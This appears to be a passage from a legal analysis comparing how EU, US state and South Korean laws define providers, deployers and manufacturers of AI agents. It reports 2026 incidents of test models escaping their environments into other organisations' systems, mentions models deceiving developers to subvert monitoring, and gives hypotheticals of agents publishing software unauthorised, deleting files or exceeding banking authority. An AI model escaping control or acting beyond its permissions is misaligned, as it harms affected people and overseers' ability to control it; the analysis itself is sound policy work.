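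Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but doubts that it would prevent the next incident. A provider can answer that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He would rather have regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, and specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its maker solves the safety problem. Cutting off access would also make sense for a model under test, for which a recall would be useless.

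The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, asking about security, independent testing and monitoring, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October, the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

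Information requests avoid much of the dispute about release, because both companies are providers of other models that are on the market. If the Commission tried to fine one of them for what an unreleased model did, a court would have to decide whether that model was on the market, unless the Commission could base its case on a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An agent updated every week

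Suppose the vendor in the hiring example releases a new version of its office agent every Monday. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the *first* making available, but the Act does not specify whether this week's version is the same system as last week's. It has a rule only for high-risk systems, which count as new systems after a substantial modification.

For an ordinary agent it is better to treat all the versions as one system, since the vendor sells one continuing service under one name. Treating each version as a new system would make the transitional rules pointless. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content, but the office agent would have lost that extra time on Monday 3 August, with its first update after the August cutoff.

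Treating them as one system is a problem because some checks belong before release, and the release may have been years ago. Suppose that in 2028 the vendor adds ranking of job applicants to the product and its sales page. Article 25(1)(c) does not help, because it makes a customer or other third party the provider, and the vendor already is the provider. The sensible answer is that the vendor is releasing a recruitment system for the first time and needs a conformity assessment first, whatever it sold before.

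That works because the sales page changed on a particular day. Schnurr also asks for guidance on ordinary systems that gradually come to support high-risk purposes. If each weekly version is slightly better at comparing CVs and customers slowly come to rely on the system for this, it isn't obvious which version to assess.

The legal status of testing updates is also unclear. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers and sends each new version to 50 of them first. Schnurr notes that such a test could be either research on the new version or use of a modified system. The distinction matters little for the ordinary agent, but with a recruitment agent, the 50 customers would be ranking real applicants with a version that the vendor may not have assessed. The vendor could apply for a real-world test under Article 60, but if the authority did not answer, the vendor would have to wait 30 days before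 presuming approval, and by then it would have released four more versions. It would do better to try each version on past applications first, or to plan for weekly updates in the original assessment.

### An agent that publishes software

An agent with an account on a public registry can release software as easily as a person can. Suppose the operations manager tells the office agent to make shift planning easier and share the result with the independent hauliers that work with the firm. The agent writes a planning tool and uploads it to a public registry under the firm's name, and 300 companies download it within a month.

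The AI Act usually will not apply, because most software is not an AI system. If the tool only applies fixed rules, it is in the same position as the scoring script on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act could still apply to it as a product with digital elements. The AI Act becomes relevant if the tool sends the workers' details to a language model to generate a rota.

In that case the logistics firm has probably placed an AI system on the market, because it had the tool developed and supplied it under its own name. It doesn't matter that the firm charged nothing. Although the firm runs lorries and does not sell software, the supply seems to be part of a commercial activity, because the firm gave the tool to business partners so that their work together would run better. The firm could fairly argue otherwise if it had put the code online as a hobby project.

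The answer is less clear if the manager never mentioned sharing and the agent chose the public registry because it was the quickest way to get the tool onto the firm's own computers. Strangers can now download the tool, but no person decided to supply it to them. The agent's permissions are the best guide here, as they are for the deployer. If the firm gave the agent an account with the right to publish, the agent's uploads are the firm's supply. If the agent opened an account that nobody had authorised, the upload looks more like an accident than a supply, at least until someone at the firm finds out and leaves the tool online.

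If the tool rates each worker's speed and gives the slowest fewer shifts, that is a high-risk use, and from December 2027 the firm would have needed a conformity assessment before the upload. The firm would have to withdraw the tool when it discovered the mistake, but taking the tool off the registry would not remove it from the 300 companies that already had it.

A scaffold can prevent most of this more easily than it can prevent an unwanted ranking. Publishing is a single step that needs an account, so the scaffold can stop there and ask for approval. A manager who sees "make this program available to the public?" understands what she is approving. The request should also include a notice that her firm may become the program's legal provider, which an office manager is unlikely to know.

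## How laws outside the EU define developers and deployers

OpenAI's internal research model never went on sale, so lawyers can dispute whether the AI Act covered it when it broke into Hugging Face. California's law on the most advanced models applies whether or not a model is sold. Colorado and South Korea divide duties between makers and users of AI differently from the EU. None of these laws is mainly about agents, but each defines differently at least one of the terms that cause trouble under the AI Act.

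| Law | Who has duties | What triggers them | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill (SB) 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Covered for the large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two groups | The same amount of training, if the model has a link to New York | Reaches models that only operate in the state |
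| Colorado, SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of decision-making software | Using the software to influence a decision about, for example, a job or a loan | The company is a deployer but not a developer |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Companies that develop AI, and companies that sell products built on it | Offering AI to others, with extra duties for uses such as hiring | The company is probably only a user |

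### Developers that have released nothing

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, whereas it becomes the provider of a model under the EU's AI Act only when it places the model on the market.

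Release still matters for one duty. A frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. This exception helps with the kinds of outside testing that Schnurr finds unclear in the EU. A developer that puts an unreleased model on a public comparison site can argue that its main purpose is to collect ratings. That argument is weaker if the developer sends a new version to a random share of its paying customers, who use the results in their work. The statute also provides a test for private previews, though the parties would have to dispute which purpose was the main one.

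SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only in-house, if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

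If OpenAI's research model passed the compute threshold, these duties applied to it whether or not it ever reached a customer. The duty to report incidents is another matter. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but there are only four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
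- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody died in the incidents of 2026, and no known damage came near a billion dollars. Only the last category of reportable incident could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, but it is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI to do so, and the state would also have to show an increase in catastrophic risk. California's definitions cover the right company early enough, but the law requires a report of an incident like this only if the last category applies.

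California's rule for modified models is simpler than the European Commission's, which sets a threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. A company that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to turn someone else's 10²⁶-operation model into a better agent would cross the Commission's threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁵, but apparently would not be a frontier developer in California.

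The vendor in the hiring example has no duties under SB 53 because it trained no model, and the same is true of almost everyone who builds agents. SB 53 handles release better than the AI Act does, but it doesn't cover the scaffold, the tools or the customer, so it can't help divide responsibility along a chain of suppliers.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law but now largely follows it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, legislators replaced a compute-based definition of large developers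 with one based on revenue.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other companies' models. So New York excludes companies that build agents this way even more plainly than California does.

The Act's reach is unusually wide because it appears to cover models that operate in New York without being available there. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a guide from an insurance publisher, gives the scope as frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in the state. The wording IRMI gives supports the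 wider reading, under which an unreleased agent running on a server in Albany would be covered if its developer met the other conditions.

Developers will have less time to report a critical safety incident in New York than in California. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary on a site that tracks bills, gives the deadline as 72 hours after a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that one has occurred. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter.

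By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement does not cover "deploy". The state may also add other kinds of rules, because Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

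### Colorado's switch from purpose to use

Colorado came closest to copying the EU's approach with its 2024 AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" AI systems, but legislators repealed the act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

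Colorado's new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending court challenge by xAI could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) instead of AI systems. It defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output, such as rankings or scores, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. ADMT becomes "covered ADMT" when it is "used to materially influence a consequential decision". Consequential decisions include those about access to or selection for employment, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services.

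A "deployer" is "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT". The law does not define "deploys". A "developer" is a person doing business in Colorado who does any of the following:

- develops a covered ADMT, or sells, licenses or otherwise offers one commercially
- develops a component designed, marketed or contracted to be part of one
- intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT so that it becomes covered

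The most important word in these definitions is "used". Colorado's law covers the office agent once someone uses its scores to choose between applicants, regardless of the purpose described in its manual, whereas EU law treats the same agent as high-risk only if its provider intended recruitment to be one of its uses.

### The hiring example in Colorado

Suppose the logistics firm is in Denver, all 120 applicants live in Colorado, and the manager types her instruction in January 2027.

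The law covers the ranking, because the agent's scores decided who got an interview and the law expressly mentions ranking and scoring as ways of influencing a decision. This is true whether the agent and its subagents count as one system or four. Even the scoring script alone would qualify, because an ADMT only has to compute, whereas an AI system in the EU must infer. Colorado exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis, but nobody analysed the script's results before the invitations went out.

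The law excludes advertising and routine scheduling, so it does not cover the job advert or the calendar bookings. By contrast, the subagent that wrote the advert may have been doing high-risk work under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because it chose the job's requirements itself.

A vendor of a general tool can rely on an exemption for technology that talks to consumers in natural language only if no person has marketed, configured or intended the tool for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The office agent's vendor has no such policy, so it does not qualify. It would not qualify even with a policy, because the first condition covers the intentions of any person, including the manager, who intended the agent to fill a job.

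The firm is the deployer. It could object that it deployed only an office agent, not a ranking tool, and a court would have to decide because the law does not define "deploys". The objection is weak, because the duties apply when the software is used in the decision, and the firm hired from the list the software produced.

In Colorado, the firm does not become a developer, because a modifier has to make "a deliberate change" to the technology itself that materially changes its use, and the manager only gave the agent a task. In the EU, the same instruction may make the firm the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) and require it to carry out a conformity assessment. Colorado also exempts companies that develop and use an ADMT for internal purposes and don't make it available to others, so the firm would still be only a deployer even if its programmer had built the ranking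 agent. That makes more sense for a company with 40 employees than treating it as a manufacturer.

The vendor is arguably a developer, because it sells software that has turned out to be a covered ADMT. But it has almost no duties to the firm, because a developer must provide documentation only where it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology to influence such decisions. The third company, which supplies the language model, is not a developer, because the term excludes a component maker that has no actual knowledge that someone integrated its component into a covered ADMT.

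That leaves the firm with all the duties to the applicants:

1. Before it uses the technology, it must notify applicants that it will do so. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain the decision in plain language, describe the role the technology played and tell the applicants about their rights.
3. On request, it must let applicants correct wrong data and offer "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable.
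4. It must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years.

The firm fails to meet the first duty for the same reason it fails to meet the AI Act's duty to inform applicants. The manager did not know on Monday that the agent would score anyone, so the firm gave no notice. A standing notice on the firm's recruitment page would easily fix this, as long as the agent's advert on the outside job board links to it.

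The second duty covers the 110 applicants who were not invited to interview. It is less clear whether the duty covers the nine who were interviewed and rejected, because the agent's ranking helped them and the manager made the final choice.

The firm must appoint a reviewer with the training and authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, not simply defer to the output, and be able to understand the principal factors behind the score. The script makes this easier because it uses four factors that anyone can read, whereas a language model that ranked the applicants directly might have given reasons that did not reflect how it reached its ranking. But the review may come weeks after the firm has filled the vacancy, so a rejected applicant may succeed in the review and still not get the job.

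Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation first. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, for example if the deduction for employment gaps put women at a disadvantage. The court then divides fault between developers and deployers, but a developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The office agent's vendor could say that it did none of those things. The law also voids contract terms that make one side cover the other's part in the discrimination, but it exempts developers whose product the customer used in an unintended way. The vendor could therefore probably keep such a term in its contract with the firm.

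### What Colorado gains and loses

Colorado's law handles purposes that emerge during a task better than the AI Act does. For example, an agent asked to reduce overtime might give the slowest workers fewer shifts, a purpose that arguably nobody intended. Colorado's definition of "consumer" includes employees, and a decision that materially reduces someone's compensation can be an adverse outcome. The firm would therefore probably have duties to those workers, regardless of what the vendor or manager intended.

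The drawback is that nobody has to test the agent before release. A developer of a recruitment agent must describe its intended uses, known limitations and training data, but does not have to pass a conformity assessment. The deduction for employment gaps would be discovered only if a rejected applicant asked about it. Under the AI Act, a provider should find such a criterion before release, at least if it tests what kinds of scripts the agent writes.

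The definitions fit changes after release badly. An "intentional and substantial modification" has to be deliberate, so an agent that gradually teaches itself to avoid part-time applicants has probably not undergone one. Developers must also tell deployers about "material updates", but these are new versions, patches and revisions that the developer knows, or should know, will affect the results. An agent's notes on one manager's preferences are hard to describe that way. Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act handles self-changing agents better because it does not require a person to make the change. The gap matters less in Colorado, because applicants' rights there depend on the use of the agent and not on whether it is still the same product.

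The law only partly addresses chains of agents. If the office agent buys scores from a screening company, that company offers a covered ADMT and is a developer, and it may be a deployer too. In a discrimination case, a court could then use the rule on dividing fault to apportion responsibility between the two companies. The rule doesn't help if the harm came from how two agents interacted and neither company was at fault.

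### Operators and users in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, its general law on AI, uses the term "AI business operator" for everyone with duties under it. It divides operators into companies that develop AI and provide it to others, and companies that use such AI to offer their own products or services.

Operators in the second class are closer to the AI Act's providers of systems than to its deployers, although English translations often make them sound like deployers by calling them "AI utilisation" or "AI-using" operators. In the hiring example, the third company that supplies the model would be a developing operator, and the office agent's vendor would be a using operator. This division matches how companies usually build agents and avoids the confusion over the word "provider" that misled Osmond and Jego.

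The logistics firm fits neither class well, because it offers no AI product or service to anyone. It fits better as a "user", the Act's term for someone who receives an AI product or service. The job applicants are "affected persons", a separate category for people whose safety or fundamental rights the AI significantly affects.

Hiring is one of the listed fields of "high-impact" AI, and operators of such AI have duties on risk management, human oversight and documentation. They must also notify users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI. In the hiring example, the vendor would have to notify the logistics firm, not the 120 applicants.

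South Korea therefore gives a firm that uses an agent on other people fewer duties than either the EU or Colorado. The problem is greatest when an agent builds another agent for in-house use. If the office agent wrote a nightly recruitment agent, the firm would arguably have an AI system that nobody had provided to it and that it was not offering to anyone else, so no operator would be responsible for it. The EU's AI Act covers a company's own use of a system through "putting into service", so the only open question there would be whether the firm counts as having had the agent developed.

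Classifying an agent by its purpose is no easier than in the EU. An operator has to check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, but the vendor of a general office agent can't know which customers will use it for hiring.

### Bills that define an AI agent

No AI statute in force in December 2026 appears to define "AI agent". Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026), a trade press article, also reports that no country has enacted a comprehensive law on agents. Older US statutes on electronic contracts define an "electronic agent", but only for questions about forming contracts.

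The most advanced bill was California's SB 1106, which the state Senate passed 39–0. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows that an Assembly committee held the bill in committee on 13 August. The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill would therefore have to start again.

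The first definition in California's SB 1106 covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose behaviour is partly random, that met three conditions. The system had to pursue multistep objectives by breaking up or delegating tasks, carry out actions such as running code or making purchases, and be able to leave its own network or its user's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1106* (2026), called this "neither simple nor broad". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that not every agent is stochastic, and that the definition would exclude an agent able to act on outside services if it did not independently leave its network. An agent that paid invoices entirely within one company's accounting system could have been excluded for the same reason.

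The July version dropped "stochastic" and reduced the test to two parts. First, an "agentic" AI must be able to work towards a complex or abstract goal by splitting it up or delegating parts of it on its own initiative, while adjusting its behaviour to results without waiting for the user. Second, it must be able to "act in the world", for example by using external tools or accessing accounts that require authentication. The definition excludes systems that only respond to direct prompts and have no network or command-line access.

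This wording describes an agent's traits better than anything in the AI Act. The office agent in the hiring example easily fits, since it split one instruction into three jobs, delegated them, and posted an advert on another company's website. The part about adjusting to results also comes close to describing an agent that writes its own tools, though it does not mention lasting changes.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed a definition that requires "multiple coordinated AI agents". The OECD makes a similar distinction, using "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several that work together. This distinction may be useful for research but would work badly in a statute. If the office agent had ranked the applicants without subagents, the definition would not have covered it, although the applicants would have received the same scores. The committee suggested "one or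 more agents", which would cover both cases.

In the end, the definition would have had little effect. The Office of Emergency Services would have had to consider agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure, and the Department of Technology would have had to list the agents that state agencies use, but vendors and their customers would have had no new duties. The committee wanted to start with a broad definition because legislators can narrow it later for particular laws. California's definition of "artificial intelligence" had appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes within 18 months.

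The one-page summary of the draft federal *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment, acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives", and makes decisions with minimal human oversight to reach a defined goal. The words "preestablished rules" could cover a conventional program that reorders stock when a shelf runs low, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. The summary focuses on competition and real choice for the customers of agents, so a broad definition may suit that purpose. That definition would be a poor basis for safety duties, because the stock program and the office agent would have the same duties.

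## Manufacturer and control in the new EU product liability rules

The AI Act regulates how companies release and use AI, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. In the EU, that right comes partly from product liability law, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and adds software to the definition of a product. It also extends the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale, for as long as the product stays within the "manufacturer's control".

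Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software. If courts treat each licence of an agent as a separate product, as they would each forklift, a customer who signs up in November 2026 will have less certain rights than one who signs up in January 2027, even though both use the same version.

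Injured people will sue under national law, but member states have little freedom to depart from the Directive. One exception concerns defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Manufacturers are normally not liable for these, but Article 18 lets a country keep an existing rule that makes them liable, or introduce one for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. A country that did so for AI agents would remove a defence that vendors are likely to use often.

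### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, even for their own use, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. Under Recital 13, cited in DataGuidance's legal news item *EU*, the developer of an AI system within the meaning of the AI Act should count as a manufacturer.

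This definition is clearer than the AI Act's about resellers. A reseller that only puts its own logo on an ordinary office agent is certainly its manufacturer under the new rules, but may or may not be its provider under the AI Act. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, accordingly treats a company that sells an agent under its own brand as liable even without fault.

In the hiring example, the office agent's vendor is liable for the whole agent, including the language model it buys from a third company. The model is a component even if the vendor only accesses it over the internet, because under the Directive, components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If the model is defective, its maker is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. This helps claimants, because even experts with complete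 logs struggle to tell which part of an agent system caused a failure.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its "reasonably foreseeable use" and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. Foreseeable use therefore counts directly against the vendor, whereas the AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. If the manual forbids a use, courts treat that as only one circumstance among several. The rule on connected products could also help someone harmed only by the combination of two companies' agents, a case in which the AI Act may leave nobody responsible.

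The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose evidence such as the agent's logs, and it presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. Even if the vendor has no logs to disclose, the court must presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The vendor can rebut either presumption.

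### Control after release

Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. A forklift maker, for example, does not pay for brakes that a careless workshop ruined two years later. Article 11(2) withdraws this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), the manufacturer has control if either of these is true:

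- It integrates or supplies a component or modifies the product, or it "authorises or consents to" someone else doing so. Software updates count as components.
- It "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through someone else.

For most agents, the ability to supply updates will be enough to establish the manufacturer's control. A vendor that runs its agent as an online service can change it at any time, so the vendor keeps control while the subscription lasts, even if it does not know what the agent is doing and could not have predicted it. This test suits agents well, because one based on command over the agent's actions would reward vendors for building less predictable products.

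The manufacturer's control is less certain when the customer holds the software. A company that sells an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot install it on customers' machines. Taken literally, the definition still covers the company because it can supply an update. If the injured person ignored the update, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. If the injured person's employer ignored it, the company still owes the full amount, because a third party's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

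The standard of safety also changes while the manufacturer keeps control of the product, because courts must consider when the product left that control, not only when it was released. An agent released in 2027 that obeys instructions hidden in web pages might meet people's expectations at first but be defective by 2029, once vendors have learned how to block such instructions. A better product on the market does not by itself make the older one defective.

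Customers also connect things to their agents. Suppose the logistics firm links the office agent to the warehouse gate's motor, and the gate closes on a driver. If the vendor offers the gate connection in its tool catalogue, it has authorised the link, but if it only supports a standard protocol through which customers can connect anything, it has hardly consented to the gate connection. Even then, the vendor can still update the agent, so it remains exposed to liability if an error in the agent's own software shut the gate at the wrong moment.

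### Agents that learn, and tools they write themselves

Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. If an agent that writes its own tools writes a harmful one, the vendor therefore cannot easily argue that a sound product went wrong by accident, because the ability to write that tool was part of the product when it was sold.

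Suppose the office agent runs short of disk space, writes a script that deletes large old files, and saves it to use later. Three months later, the script deletes wedding photos that a warehouse worker had stored on the firm's drive. She can claim against the vendor for the destruction of her private data.

The vendor will argue that the script did not exist when it sold the agent, but that defence fails if the vendor can still update the agent, because the defect then comes from software within its control. The definition of control does not require the vendor to have authorised this particular script if it can supply updates. Even if a court held that the script was outside the vendor's control, the worker could argue that an agent free to write and run deletion scripts without a backup was defective from the start.

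The script probably does not make the logistics firm the manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), a person becomes the manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. An agent is not a person, so a change it makes on its own initiative should not shift liability to its user. The vendor remains liable, much as it remains the provider under the AI Act when an agent substantially modifies itself.

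The Directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product safety law, which for high-risk AI systems probably means the AI Act. Most agents are not high-risk. Where safety law sets no threshold for a product, Article 4(18) applies nearly the same test as the Blue Guide. Under Article 4(18), a change is substantial if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it and it affects the hazard or raises the risk.

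Connecting an office agent to a warehouse gate would probably be a substantial modification. The firm could then be liable to the driver as the manufacturer of the modified agent if the vendor had not consented to the link, but not for a defect in a part its change did not affect. The test is harder to apply if the vendor never wrote a risk assessment, which is likely for an ordinary office agent. A court would have to decide whether to treat the vendor as having foreseen nothing or to ask what a careful vendor would have foreseen.

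### An agent that its user assembled

A user who installs OpenClaw at home assembles the agent from the free software, a model and a set of skills. Suppose a man's agent, assembled this way, tidies an online album he shares with his sister and deletes all her photos. She has suffered a listed kind of damage, but it is hard to find anyone liable for it under the Directive.

The volunteers who wrote the software and the skills are exempt, because Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Her brother fits the definition of a manufacturer because he developed a product for his own use. But "putting into service" requires a commercial activity, and he was only sorting photos. He may still be liable under his country's ordinary negligence law.

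That leaves the model's maker, which supplies its product commercially and can update it. It controls only the model, not the whole agent, so the sister would have to show that the model itself was defective. She could point out that the maker knows people connect models to tools that delete files, and that courts must consider the foreseeable effect of connected products. The maker could answer that the defect lay in how her brother designed the agent, which is a defence for component makers under Article 11(1)(f). That defence would be strong if he had given the agent permission to delete anything without asking.

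The result changes when the use is commercial. A photographer who assembles the same agent for her business is its manufacturer and has put it into service, so she is liable if it deletes a client's private pictures. A company that sells a ready-made OpenClaw service is liable too.

### An agent that escapes during a test

In 2026, agents being tested at several AI companies got into other organisations' systems. Gianmarco Gori told Soares that under the Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. This leaves open whether an AI company need only say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

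Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it had not yet placed the agent on the market or put it into service. The provision does not mention the manufacturer's will.

If the agent was already on sale, the company's intentions are no defence, because liability does not depend on fault. Losing control of the agent when it escaped does not help the company either, because the weakness that allowed the escape must have existed before then. The company's best argument would be that the escaped copy was a test version, perhaps with its usual refusals reduced, and not the product it sells.

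If the company had never released the agent, the company would probably win, however careless it had been. A prototype that hacks its way onto a server in Paris has not reached the market, because nobody supplied it. An injured person could argue that the company had put it into service, which the Directive defines as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one does not require an intended purpose, and the Directive has no exemption for testing. But a court would have to stretch the word "use" to cover a program running on a server without the server owner's knowledge.

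Gori's question about precautions belongs to negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place. A judge could ask whether the company had isolated the test network, watched the logs and stopped the agent in time. That is a more sensible test for an escaped prototype, but the injured person would normally have to prove carelessness without the help of the Directive's presumptions.

The organisations whose systems the agents entered in 2026 could not have claimed under the Directive, because only natural persons can. A private user of a hacked platform might have a claim if an agent destroyed personal files, but not if it only read them.

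### Losses the Directive does not cover

Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

| What a defective agent does | Is there a claim under the Directive? |
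|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in a private house, and the pipes burst | Yes, for the damaged property |
| Deletes a family's photos | Yes, for the destroyed data |
| Deletes a firm's customer records | No, because a firm cannot claim and the data are professional |
| Sells a private investor's shares by mistake | No, because the investor has lost only money |
| Rejects a qualified job applicant unfairly | No, because a lost chance of a job is not listed damage |

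In the hiring example, one of the 110 applicants whom the agent passed over might be able to prove that the deduction for employment gaps was discriminatory and kept her from getting the job. She would still have no claim under the Directive for the lost wages. A breach of the AI Act can lead a court to presume that a product is defective, but it does not expand the kinds of damage the Directive covers.

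Her position would change only if the rejection caused a medically recognised illness, in which case she could also claim the earnings she lost because of it. She would still have to persuade a court that an unfair ranking makes office software unsafe, which would be difficult. Equal-treatment law and the GDPR offer her better prospects, and the Directive does not affect her rights under either.

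### JPMorgan's terms for customers with agents

Bad trades and mistaken payments are a more immediate problem than injuries. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts, generally because the customers had shared their login details. Some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, and many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. According to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts.

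JPMorgan Chase also makes customers responsible for agents that get through. The *Terms of use* for its website cover any software or service that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone. Such an agent must identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The customer is responsible for errors that result when the agent misreads instructions, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from Citi and Bank of America, and PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports one from Wells Fargo.

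Suppose a customer tells her agent to sell ten shares and it sells 100. The share price then rises by $15, so she misses $1,350 in gains on the 90 extra shares. Under JPMorgan's clause, she cannot pass that loss to the bank, although the terms also preserve the bank's obligations to clients under applicable law. The clause does not affect any claim she has against the agent's vendor.

The Directive would not help a European customer in the same position. Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from excluding its liability to an injured person by contract, but the bank did not make the agent. The vendor made it, but the Directive does not cover losses from bad trades, so the vendor has no liability under the Directive to exclude. The Directive would not stop even a bank that sold its own trading agent from using JPMorgan's wording for bad trades, although contract law or financial regulation might.

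Limiting what the agent can do would protect this customer better. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Hong reports that users had to approve trades and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. That approval step would have given the customer a chance to notice that the order was for 100 shares.

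## Proposals that start from the agent's acts

Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive requires an approval step for an ordinary trading agent. Both laws start from a product that somebody releases. Several legal scholars, and some statutes older than language models, start instead from what the software did and for whom. This avoids some of the problems of defining agents, because a payment or an email has a date, a recipient and usually an account holder, even if lawyers cannot agree how many systems sent it or what those systems were for.

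### An inventory of what the agent can do

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should first list all of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, then use the list to work out which laws apply. The paper sorts business agents into categories and matches the typical actions of each to legislation. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act applies if a coding agent's code goes into products with digital elements. A finance agent that gives investment advice comes under MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services.

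For the hiring example, the list might look like this:

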